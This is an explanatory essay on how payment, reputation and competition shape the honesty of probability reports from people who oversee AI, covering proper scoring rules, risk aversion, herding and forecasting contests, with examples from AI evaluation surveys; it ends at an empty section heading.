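# Incentives for honest probability reports from the people who supervise AI

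## What an honest probability report is, and who is asked for one

Companies, governments and researchers who oversee AI systems often need someone to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a new model could help someone build a weapon, that a chatbot's answer is correct, or that AI will cause a particular harm by 2030. The number the person states, from 0 to 1 or as a percentage, is a probability report. The report is honest if it matches what the person believes, even if that belief is inaccurate. Whether people report honestly depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose by it. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have studied this for decades, mostly outside AI.

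Suppose a safety evaluator, who tests AI models and reports on their risks, spends two weeks with a new model. She privately believes there is a 10% chance that it will give serious help to a cyberattacker within a year of release. She knows the developer hopes for a low figure, and she reports 5%.

That report is dishonest even if 5% proves to be the better estimate. The developer's hopes give her an outside stake, meaning something to gain or lose from the report apart from its accuracy. But a report can also contain a bad number when nobody has shaded it.

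She might believe 5% when the evidence, read well, supports 30%. This is a real concern on questions like hers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, leaves open whether even superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) can usefully estimate the chance that a model's capability helps an attacker with a given step of a cyberattack. If nobody can, an honest report of that chance is only a guess.

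Or she might have stopped testing early. Ten more hours would have moved her from 5% to 15%, but nobody was paying for them. She reports exactly what she believes, but she hasn't done enough testing for that belief to be useful.

Or she has a view, such as "unlikely, though I wouldn't be astonished", but no skill at turning it into a number. Experts have this trouble too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much language models would add to each factor in a model of ransomware attacks. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for a factor and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task tied to a factor, although harder tasks generally led to higher estimates. It is hard to tell from outside whether these experts were careless or confused by the numbers, or whether the second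 really thought the tasks made no difference.

It is useful to distinguish these failures because they have different remedies. Paying evaluators for accuracy may get them to do the ten hours of testing, but it won't teach them to tell 3% from 10%. A course in probability won't help with an evaluator who can already tell them apart and writes the lower one anyway.

### Calibration and the Brier score

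Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims come true. Suppose the evaluator has given 20% to fifty claims. If ten came true, she is well calibrated at 20%; if twenty did, her reports were too low. A single report is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, so measuring calibration requires a long record, which few people who assess AI risk have.

Good calibration does not show that a person's probability reports are useful or honest. If one claim in five of a given type comes true, a person who reports 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling dangerous models from harmless ones. An evaluator who privately overestimates the risk, and reports lower probabilities to please a client, may also end up with an excellent record by accident.

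The Brier score can grade a single report by squaring the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the model does help an attacker, the evaluator's report of 5% scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, while the 10% she believed would have scored 0.81. If it does not, 5% scores 0.0025 and 10% would have scored 0.01.

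By her own estimate, the dishonest report will score better nine times out of ten, but it will do worse on average. Given her real belief, her expected score is 0.0925 if she writes 5% and 0.09 if she writes 10%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a person's expected score is best when the report is honest. The difference is small, though. If the developer docked her $1,000 for each full point of Brier score, writing 5% instead of 10% would cost her $2.50 in expectation, and almost any outside stake is worth more than that.

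### How anyone can tell

Nobody can observe a belief, so researchers have to infer whether a report is honest. In the laboratory, they can tell people the odds and check whether they report them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the odds that a random draw would pick a red urn over a blue one, then asked for the probability of red. A student told that the chance is eight in ten should write 80%, and the experimenters counted any other number as false. They use that label for clarity and do not presume that every student understood the stated odds to be the true ones, so a false report may reflect confusion.

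To separate confusion from the effect of the reward, the experimenters held the task fixed and varied what students knew about the payment. They used a binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, here $8, so that a person's attitude to risk should not matter. Students who saw the exact chances attached to each possible report gave more false reports than students who did not, and their errors leaned towards 50%. Since both groups faced the same urns, confusion about the urns cannot explain the difference. The same kind of comparison works without known odds, such as when people estimate their own rank in a contest. It can show that an incentive changes reports, but it cannot by itself show which individuals misreported or, without known odds, which group's reports were closer to its beliefs.

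Nobody can assign people a belief about whether an AI model is dangerous, and developers rarely run controlled comparisons on their own staff. The remaining evidence is admissions, in which a person later says that the probability they first reported was not what they meant, or not what they now think. Admissions are awkward evidence, as a survey inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates.

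In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold that triggers extra safety obligations. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff, according to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026). The company asked them whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software could, with more than 50% probability, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, so staff running the survey contacted all five. Anthropic reports that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold,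 or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it published the result as 0 of 16.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It found that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. The reviewers also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. They had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but they had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

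The revised answers are consistent with nearly every failure described above. Respondents who had misread the threshold had trouble matching a belief to the question. Those who changed their minds on reflection may not have thought hard the first time. A respondent who sensed which answer the company would prefer might have replaced an honest report with a dishonest one. Nobody followed up with the eleven who had answered "unlikely", so any mistakes in the opposite direction would have gone undetected.

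The lowest available answer was also too broad. It was "less than 50%", so an employee who believed the probability was 2% and one who believed it was 45% could both honestly tick the same box. METR recommended adding an option for under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

### Who reports, to whom, and when the answer comes

Resolution is the moment when someone settles whether the event happened, so that a report can be scored. The people who supervise AI differ most in how their reports are resolved.

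Members of expert panels are the most like ordinary forecasters. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists to answer five or six questions roughly every month. They report to the institute, which publishes the group's medians and spreads for policymakers and anyone else interested. The questions have written rules for resolving them. For example, the question on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is resolved using scores reported by the research group Epoch AI, with at least three outside experts as a fallback. Some forecasts were for dates within months of the survey, and others were for dates as late as 2040.

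One of the institute's long-range questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040; a quarter of the panel gave 81% or more, and another quarter 30% or less. Well before then, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by thousands of AI agents, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* On a Brier score, where lower is better, the 60% forecast earns 0.16, the 81% about 0.04 and the 30% 0.49. All three reports may have been honest.

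Some of the panel's numbers are harder to interpret. For one question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the paper first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. That is a different quantity, and the institute later corrected the wording. Murphy and colleagues dropped another question, on AI tutoring in schools, because so many people had misunderstood it.

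Other panels supply numbers for risk models through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability reports from specialists. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts investigate, discuss and then estimate how much a language model would raise each probability in an attack scenario. They give a best guess and a range to the people building the risk model. Most of these estimates can never be checked against an outcome, because each compares an attack with AI's help to the same attack without it, and at most one of the two will happen.

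Safety evaluators report to the developer, and sometimes to a regulator or the public, often in words rather than numbers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Nobody can compute a Brier score for "low" or "plausible". Even if evaluators gave a number, it would be hard to check unless a catastrophe settled the matter. A model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe causes none nineteen times in twenty, and a year without one looks much the same whether the right figure was 5% or 0.1%. Anthropic's sixteen employees were also in this position when they evaluated their own employer's product.

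Judges decide whether an AI system's answer is right, often with a stated confidence, and report to the researchers or the company running the test. Their reports can resolve immediately. If a judge gives 80% to a chemistry answer and the answer key shows it is correct, the score is 0.04. But supervision matters most on questions that have no answer key, and a judge's report on those may never resolve.

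Raters label or compare AI outputs for pay, often to produce training data. A rater who picks the better of two replies usually gives no probability, although the choice implies a probability above 50% that the chosen reply is better. The company can compare the choice with other raters' choices, but this measures agreement and may not measure truth.

### Money, reputation and intrinsic motives

Paying people encourages honest reports only when the amount depends on how the report scores. Murphy and colleagues note that much earlier survey work on AI paid people just for taking part; their own panel adds prizes for accuracy to a basic fee of $2,000 a year for experts. Prizes need careful design, because a contest with a single winner can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting their beliefs (Witkowski, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*).

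Reputational incentives reward people through what others think of them, and these incentives can conflict. An evaluator whose honest estimate is 10% should report 10% to build a reputation for skill, but may report 5% to build a reputation for loyalty.

Intrinsic incentives need no outside reward. Some people dislike lying, some enjoy getting a hard question right, and some don't want to feel guilty about a dangerous model.

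Panel members usually face all three, and for many of them money is the weakest. The institute pays its superforecasters about $83 a survey, half the experts' rate, yet the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44. The two groups also differ in their habits and in the demands on their time, so the comparison cannot show which motive explains the gap, but it counts against the idea that the fee determines how much effort people make.

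For safety evaluators, reputation is the largest incentive. Their money generally comes from salaries, grants or fees, which are an outside stake rather than a reward for accuracy. Readers often have little besides the evaluator's name by which to judge a report. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

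Judges in experiments can earn a bonus for accuracy when the experimenter knows the answers. Raters typically earn an hourly or per-item rate and risk losing the job if they disagree too often with the answers used to check their work, so a rater who thinks the majority is wrong has a financial reason to vote with it.

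## Theory of paying for accuracy

Paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened can encourage her to lie. Suppose the evaluator from the last section, who believes there is a 10% chance that the model will help a cyberattacker, earns $1 for each percentage point. If she reports 10%, she expects 0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × $90 = $82. If she reports 0%, she expects $90. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives a similar example of a weather forecaster who is 70% sure of sun and does best by claiming to be certain.

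### Quadratic and logarithmic payments

Turning the Brier score into a payment solves the problem. Let p be the probability she believes, r the one she reports, and x the outcome (1 or 0, as before). She receives M × (1 − (x − r)²), where M is the most she can earn. If the event happens she gets M × (1 − (1 − r)²), and if it does not she gets M × (1 − r²). Weighting these by p and 1 − p and collecting terms gives her expected payment:

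M × [1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²]

Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero if she is honest and lowers her payment if she is not. A dishonest report therefore costs her M(p − r)² on average, whatever she believes. With M at $100, reporting 5% when she believes 10% costs her an average of 25 cents. Because the cost grows with the square of the gap between her belief and her report, small lies cost almost nothing, and a gap of one percentage point costs her one cent.

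The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this kind of score for weather forecasts in 1950. Two years later the statistician I. J. Good proposed one based on the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Payers usually add a constant so that she does not owe money. At $100 per unit of logarithm, a forecaster who believes 10% but reports 5% loses an average of 100 × [0.1 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.9 ln(0.90/0.95)], or about $2.07.

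Part of the difference from 25 cents arises because the logarithmic rule puts more money at risk. If she reports 10%, her payment is $80 lower when the event happens than when it doesn't under the quadratic rule, and about $220 lower under the logarithmic one. But even per dollar at risk, this lie loses her about three times as much under the logarithmic rule. The gap widens for rare events. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses less than a cent under the quadratic rule and $1.41 under the logarithmic one. Neyman's thesis recommends the logarithmic rule when the payer cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. But a forecaster who reports 0% loses an infinite amount if the event happens, so in practice the payer has to forbid the most extreme reports.

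Under a proper rule, other reports may tie with the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because the supervisor's report doesn't affect her pay. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper.

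There are many other strictly proper rules. In 1971 the mathematician Leonard Savage showed that, for every strictly proper rule, the payment an honest forecaster expects forms an upward-bending curve when plotted against her belief, and that every such curve yields a strictly proper rule. Under the $100 quadratic rule the curve is U-shaped, with an expected payment of $100 if she is certain either way and $75 if she believes 50%. If she believes 10% but reports 5%, her expected payment is the height, at 10%, of the straight line that touches the curve at 5%. The line is below the curve at 10%, and the gap is the amount she expects to lose by misreporting.

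The same gap measures the value of learning something. If new evidence moves her belief from 5% to 10%, she gains by updating her report exactly what she would lose by still reporting 5%. So a rule that barely penalises small lies also pays very little for small improvements in knowledge.

### When a higher report costs money

Now suppose the evaluator loses B dollars for each unit of risk she reports, perhaps because clients prefer reassuring evaluators. A full unit is the distance from 0% to 100%, so if B is $10 she loses ten cents per percentage point. She now wants to minimise M(p − r)² + Br, and her best report is

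r = p − B/(2M)

If M is $100, a B of $10 is enough to make her report 5% when she believes the probability is 10%. Lowering her report by five points saves her 50 cents in lost business and costs her 25 cents in expected score.

The amount of shading does not depend on what she believes. A stake that turns 50% into 45% would also turn 4% into 0%, and the second change might affect someone's decision even if the first does not. Limiting the shading also takes a lot of money. M has to be at least fifty times B to keep her report within one percentage point of her belief. If she expects to lose $1,000 of future work for every extra percentage point of risk she reports, B is $100,000 and M must be at least $5 million.

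A logarithmic payment distorts her report less in this case. At $100 per unit of logarithm, the $10 stake lowers her report only from 10% to about 9.2%, and no finite stake would make her report zero. A payer who knew B could also undo the shading by adding B/(2M) to her report. But usually only the evaluator knows how much business she expects to lose, and she has little reason to tell the payer.

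### Risk aversion

All of this assumes that she cares only about her average payment. Most people also dislike uncertainty, and under the quadratic rule they can avoid it by reporting 50%, which pays $75 whatever happens. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. An analyst who is cautious enough prefers the certain $75 and reports 50%.

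Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that under the usual proper scoring rules, including the quadratic and logarithmic ones, risk-averse people report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, and that more risk-averse people shift their reports further. The size of the shift also depends on how much other money they take into account. For example, an evaluator who values every doubling of her money equally and believes the probability is 10% will report about 22% if she considers the quadratic payment in isolation, but 10.7% if she also counts $1,000 in the bank.

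This suggests keeping the payments small. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (1988) showed that if a forecaster has no other stake in the event, her best report approaches her belief as the payment shrinks to zero (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, 1999). However, Armantier and Treich find that reducing a payment that stays above zero can increase the distortion for people who become more willing to gamble a given share of their income as that income grows. A small M also increases the effect of the outside stake in the previous formula. Someone paying an evaluator who is both cautious and worried about her clients may therefore have to choose which distortion to reduce.

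If the payer knew exactly how much the evaluator valued each extra dollar, he could adjust the payments to cancel her risk aversion. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed correcting the reports instead. The researcher pays people to report on events with known odds, such as dice rolls, and records how far each person's reports differ from those odds. If someone reports 22% when the odds are 10%, the researcher can later interpret her report of 22% on an open question as a belief of 10%.

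This takes many extra questions per person. It also fails for anyone who reports exactly 50% across a range of known odds, because the researcher cannot tell which belief led to the report. According to *Lossed in translation*, a paper on recovering beliefs from people who especially dislike losses, such reports are more common than standard theories of risk aversion can explain.

### Paying in chances instead of dollars

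The binarized scoring rule, which the experiment with red and blue urns used, is meant to avoid the problem from the start. In the version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), the experimenter waits for the outcome and then draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. A forecaster who reported 10% has a 99% chance of winning if the event did not happen and a 19% chance if it did.

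However she feels about risk, she will want the highest chance of winning. Before the outcome is known, that chance is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)², which is the quadratic formula without the dollars. An honest report (r = p) maximises it.

Edi Karni formally studied a related method in 2009. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide to this type of procedure, traces the method to a 1981 proposal by Grether. The experimenter draws a random percentage. When the draw is below the forecaster's report, she wins a prize if the event happens. When it is above, she gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning the same prize. Suppose she believes 10% but reports 5%. Her lie matters only if the draw falls between 5% and 10%. If the draw is 7%, she gets a ticket with a 7% chance instead of a bet she thinks has a 10% chance.

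These methods deal with risk aversion, but they do not make lying more expensive. With a $100 prize, reporting 5% when she believes 10% lowers her chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point under the binarized rule, which is worth 25 cents. Under Karni's method, she loses half as much. Both methods also rely on people taking the stated chances at face value, and many students in the urn experiment apparently did not.

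Still, some use of chance seems unavoidable if the payer knows nothing about a person's attitude to risk. Liu and Saona prove that if a rule pays fixed dollar amounts and keeps honesty optimal at every degree of risk aversion, its payments can at most separate beliefs above 50% from beliefs below it. Except for claims of complete certainty, such a rule pays the same for 2% as for 45%, so it would be as uninformative about small risks as the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey. If the payer knows that people's risk aversion stays below some limit, a dollar payment constructed in *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, keeps misreports within a fixed bound.

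### Stakes in the event, and hedging

The evaluator might also own shares in the developer, which would fall in value if the developer's model helped an attacker. If her report does not affect the share price and she does not mind risk, the shares do not make her less honest, because nothing she writes changes what she will lose on them.

If she is risk-averse, her shares give her a reason to overstate the danger. Extra money is worth most to her if the shares have fallen, and a higher report pays more in that case, so the score works as insurance. With a quadratic payment of up to $100 and no shares, risk aversion moves her report towards 50%. In Armantier and Treich's analysis, it moves her report towards 25% instead if she gains $50 when the event happens. By the same arithmetic, it moves her report towards 75% if she loses $50. However, if readers of her report would sell the shares,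 a high number costs her money, which pushes her report down again, as in the formula with B. Knowing that an evaluator owns shares is therefore not enough to tell which way her report is biased.

Paying in chances of winning a prize does not solve the problem of a supervisor with a stake in the event, as Hossain and Okui acknowledge. Their method, the binarized scoring rule, assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that ordinary dollar payments need this assumption too, as well as indifference to risk. Suppose she believes the chance of an incident is 10%, and $100 would be worth twice as much to her after an incident because she would have lost her job. Her best report under the binarized rule is then about 18%. If the event is a catastrophe after which nobody could collect a prize, her best report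 is zero. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 result by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can recover the belief of someone with a stake in the event unless the payer fully knows how that person values money.

If she can also bet on the event, her report may contain no information about her belief. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays three dollars for every dollar staked if the event happens, so that it breaks even at a probability of 25%. Armantier and Treich show that if she is risk-averse and the scoring rule is quadratic, she will report exactly 25% over a range of beliefs and change only the size of her bet. She uses the bet to profit from what she knows and the report to balance her money between the two outcomes. A reader of the report would learn only the odds on offer, which were already public. This could affect a forecasting panel whose members trade on the same questions in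 a prediction market.

### Paying for the work behind a report

An honest report may not be very useful if the person stopped testing too early. In principle, payments for accuracy can also reward her for continuing to test. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster whose probability is p expects to be paid M × (1 − p + p²). Suppose a test would change her probability to q. The average of q over the possible results must equal p, because if she expected the test to raise her probability, she should have raised it already. Only the squared term therefore changes on average, from p² to the average of q². The difference is the variance of q, so the test raises her expected payment by M times that variance.

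Suppose ten hours of testing would move her estimate from 10% to either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. The variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. With M at $100, she earns 25 cents for the ten hours. Paying her even $50 an hour would require an M of $200,000.

The reward is even smaller for rarer events. A test that settled the question completely would earn her M × p(1 − p) on average, which is $9 if she starts at 10% and 99 cents if she starts at 1%. A test that moved her from 1% to either 0.5% or 1.5% would earn her a quarter of a cent. The logarithmic payment of $100 per unit would pay more, about 13 cents for that test and $1.45 for the comparable one that starts from 10%, but nobody would work ten hours for either amount.

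*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the rule that most rewards testing when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. For a yes-or-no event, the best rule lets a supervisor choose between two bets that are worth the same to her before she tests. If she starts at 10% and the maximum is $100, one bet pays $100 if the event happens and the other pays $11.11 if it does not, so each is worth $10 to her. If testing moves her to 15%, the bet on the event is worth $15, and if it moves her to 5%, the bet against it is worth $10.56. Her average expected payment with the test is $12.78, which is $2.78 more than without it. That gain is eleven times what the quadratic rule pays for the same test, and for the test that starts from 1% it is a hundred times as much.

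Economists call this rule V-shaped, because a graph of her expected payment against her belief has a sharp corner at the starting belief. Her expected payment rises in proportion to the distance between her belief and the starting belief, while under the quadratic rule it rises in proportion to the square of that distance.

The rule has a serious weakness for anyone who needs an actual probability, because it pays the same for every report above the starting belief. An evaluator who concludes that the risk is 90% could please her client by writing 11% and lose nothing, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this in theory, but the penalty for lying would also be tiny, and even a modest outside stake would outweigh it. If the maximum payment is fixed, increasing the reward for the work leaves less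 money for rewarding an exact report.

The payer also has to know the starting belief. If he does, the quadratic rule can be arbitrarily far from the best available, but Li and colleagues show that it is within a constant factor of the best when he needs one rule for every possible starting belief. The quadratic rule is also best in a 1989 model by Kent Osband, where each extra unit of precision costs the forecaster the same amount. When the payer has only a rough idea of what evidence people can obtain, Chen and Yu's *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic rule is best in some circumstances and the logarithmic rule in others.

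Testing usually involves a series of decisions about whether to continue. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who must predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin and can toss it as often as she likes today, paying for each toss. They derive an index that ranks proper rules by how accurate her final estimate will be when tosses are cheap, and find the rule that does best on it. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) considers evidence that arrives over time, and shows that in some cases the best rule is not V-shaped. The pair of bets above shows how a fixed corner can discourage further testing. Suppose the evaluator spends a week looking for a dangerous capability, finds nothing, and lowers her belief from 10% to 6%. If the next test can only move her to 3% or 9%, she will choose the bet against the event either way,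 so the test is worth nothing to her and she stops.

Evaluators usually test for many capabilities at once, and spreading the budget evenly across them can be wasteful. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when trying to get students to grade one another's work carefully. In their example, a grader checks n items, and careful checking has a one-in-n chance of revealing the right mark for each. If the teacher pays separately for every item out of a fixed budget, the reward for careful work shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the grader instead checks every item and then chooses one to be scored on, the reward does not shrink, because she will probably know the right mark for at least one. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) extends the idea to people who can choose which tasks to work on, using rules that require several correct predictions instead of one.

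*Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) applies these ideas to junior staff at private investment firms, whose employers cannot easily observe how hard they have researched a deal. Liu and Saona add risk aversion, which does not always reduce what an analyst will pay for research. In one example, an analyst starts with an estimate of 50%, can pay for research that will move it to 25% or 75%, and wins a prize if she picks the right side. If she is indifferent to risk, she will pay up to 25% of the prize for the research. If she is moderately risk-averse, she will pay up to 26.3%, because research also makes her income less uncertain. An extremely cautious analyst will pay almost nothing, because she considers only the worst case, and she can lose with or without the research.

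All these rules are meant for work the payer cannot see. If he can inspect an evaluator's test logs, he can pay her $500 for the ten hours instead of offering a quadratic payment of up to $200,000, although she might still work carelessly.

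## Theory of reputation, ranking and reports that change decisions

Witkowski and colleagues point out that scoring-rule payments are rare outside the laboratory. Forecasters more often hope that accurate reports will bring them clients, a promotion or first place in a ranking. In many economic models, a forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy does better by reporting something other than what she believes.

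### Wanting to look well informed

Suppose an economist is forecasting next year's growth. The public estimate is 2%. Her private research points to 4%, and she considers the two about equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, ask what she will report if she cares only about how good her clients think her research is. The clients judge this afterwards by comparing her forecast with actual growth.

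Suppose they trust her to be honest. When they hear 3%, they work out that her research pointed to 4%, and they will be impressed if growth turns out to be near 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she wants them to think her research pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with that finding would report 2.5%, so she reports 2.5%.

In general, if an honest forecaster would give her own research a weight of w, this one gives it w² and gives the rest to the public estimate. Here w is a half, so the weight falls to a quarter. If her research deserved a weight of only 0.2, she would give it 0.04 and roughly repeat the public estimate. She has no incentive to underweight her research if it is perfect or if there is no public estimate.

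Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. If they know that she halves the distance to 2%, they can double it to undo the shading, but then she has a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is no equilibrium (a situation in which each side is doing the best it can given what the other does) where clients learn exactly what she found. There are equilibria with vaguer reports, including one where she reveals only whether her research was above or below the public estimate. If that estimate has a typical error of one percentage point, clients treat "above" as a forecast of about 2.6% and "below" as about 1.4%, however far from the estimate her research was. These forecasts are right on average, so a check for bias would find nothing wrong, even though they leave out much of what she knew.

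In *Reputational cheap talk* (economists' term for statements that take no money or effort to make is "cheap talk"), Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove that reports won't be fully honest for almost any kind of finding that can vary continuously. They also analyze a simpler case with a yes-or-no event, which is closer to what safety evaluators do. Suppose an evaluator can only call a model "dangerous" or "safe", and everyone will later learn which it was. Her test is right three times in four, as far as anyone knows, and better evaluators have more accurate tests. Before testing, everyone puts the chance of danger at 10%.

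The test comes back positive, which raises her belief to 25%. Clients will think more of her if her verdict proves right, and "safe" is still three times as likely to be right, so she says "safe". She would have said the same after a negative test, so the clients learn nothing from her verdict. With a test this accurate, honest verdicts are an equilibrium only if the starting belief is between 25% and 75%. The desire for a good reputation therefore encourages honesty least when the danger is rare. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of the theory by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, though other parts of their behaviour did not fit the standard model.

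Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster would report honestly if her clients committed in advance to judge her only by the size of her errors, because they would no longer be trying to guess what she had found. A published Brier score might have this effect on probability reports. But clients would have to stick to the score even when they could learn more about her skill by looking closely at her record, and they have no obvious reason to do so.

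Shading towards the public estimate also depends on the forecaster not knowing how good she is. If she does know, she may instead exaggerate how far her estimate is from the public one. Skilled forecasters have better information, so their estimates differ more from the public one, and a forecaster who wants to seem skilled can imitate them. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that people early in their careers should therefore be cautious and experienced people bold.

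*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge choosing between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, the largest possible difference in knowledge. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert is honest and the quack picks messages at random, in proportion to how often each is true. To keep the quack from favouring some messages over others, the judge has to reward extreme ones. This result is encouraging for honesty, but few people who assess AI risk know the truth in advance.

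An evaluator may also lean towards one answer. In *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), experts on a panel want a reputation for skill but dislike reporting against their leaning. An auditor decides whether to publish each expert's leaning, only how many experts lean each way, or neither. The paper assumes a penalty so large that no expert makes a report that matches neither her evidence nor her leaning. So if an evaluator known to favour release calls an AI model dangerous, her evidence must point that way, but if she calls it safe, readers can't tell whether she is following her evidence or her leaning. When the auditor publishes only how many experts lean each way, readers usually can't tell which experts reported against their leaning.

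### Following the person who spoke first

Reputation can also make forecasters copy one another. Suppose the starting belief in the previous example is 40% instead of 10%, and two evaluators with independent tests give their verdicts in turn. The first gets a negative result and honestly says "safe", which lowers everyone's belief to about 18%. The second gets a positive result. The two results cancel out, so her belief is back at 40%, where saying "safe" is still better for her reputation. She therefore also says "safe", and the public record shows agreement even though the test results conflict.

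The best-known model of this kind of herding was published by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in 1990. In it, managers decide one after another, and the second may ignore her own information. They attributed this mainly to their assumption that skilled people tend to see the same thing while unskilled people see only noise. Agreement then looks like a sign of skill, and a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else damages her reputation less than one who is wrong alone.

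Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding doesn't need this assumption, as the example with independent tests illustrates. It doesn't need a second person either, since the economist at the start was herding on a public estimate. If panel members report before they see one another's answers, they can't copy the first speaker, but they can still lean towards what they all knew beforehand.

### When only the best score wins

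Contests tend to push reports in the opposite direction. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If everyone reports 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 61% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which raises her chance to 60%. The change worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

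The other nine can make the same calculation. One stable outcome is that six forecasters report 100% and four report 0%. Each again has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can improve their chance by changing their report. A forecaster who switched from 100% to 0% would share a 40% chance with four others, which leaves her with 8%. None of the ten reports the 60% that they all believe. Averaging all ten reports still gives 60%, but following the winner's report gives 100% or 0%.

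The best forecaster may have no chance of winning a competition if she is honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability of an event is 50%. Alice honestly reports 50%, Bob reports 90% and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it does not.

Forecasts of quantities change in a similar way. If the economist from earlier enters a contest with a very large number of rivals, all with research as good as hers, she gives her own finding a weight of about 0.62 in Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium. She then forecasts 3.2%, compared with 3% if she is honest and 2.5% if she is trying to impress trusting clients. She moves further from the public estimate of 2% because most of her rivals will forecast close to it, and she would have to share a win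 there with many of them. Real forecasters may want to impress clients, rank well and get a particular outcome, and *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) puts all three motives into one model.

Even a small prize for coming first can outweigh a payment for accuracy. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who earn a proper score but also care about beating a rival typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster believes 80% and knows that her rival will report 90%. If she reports honestly, she wins only if the event does not happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance. Reporting 91% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens. Under a quadratic payment of up to $100, the lie costs her $1.21 on average, so a bonus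 of more than about $2 for winning makes it worthwhile.

This exaggeration makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a reader who knows the forecasters were competing can correct for the exaggeration. They also propose scoring rules that reward forecasters jointly, which gives forecasters less reason to compete.

### Do more questions solve the problem?

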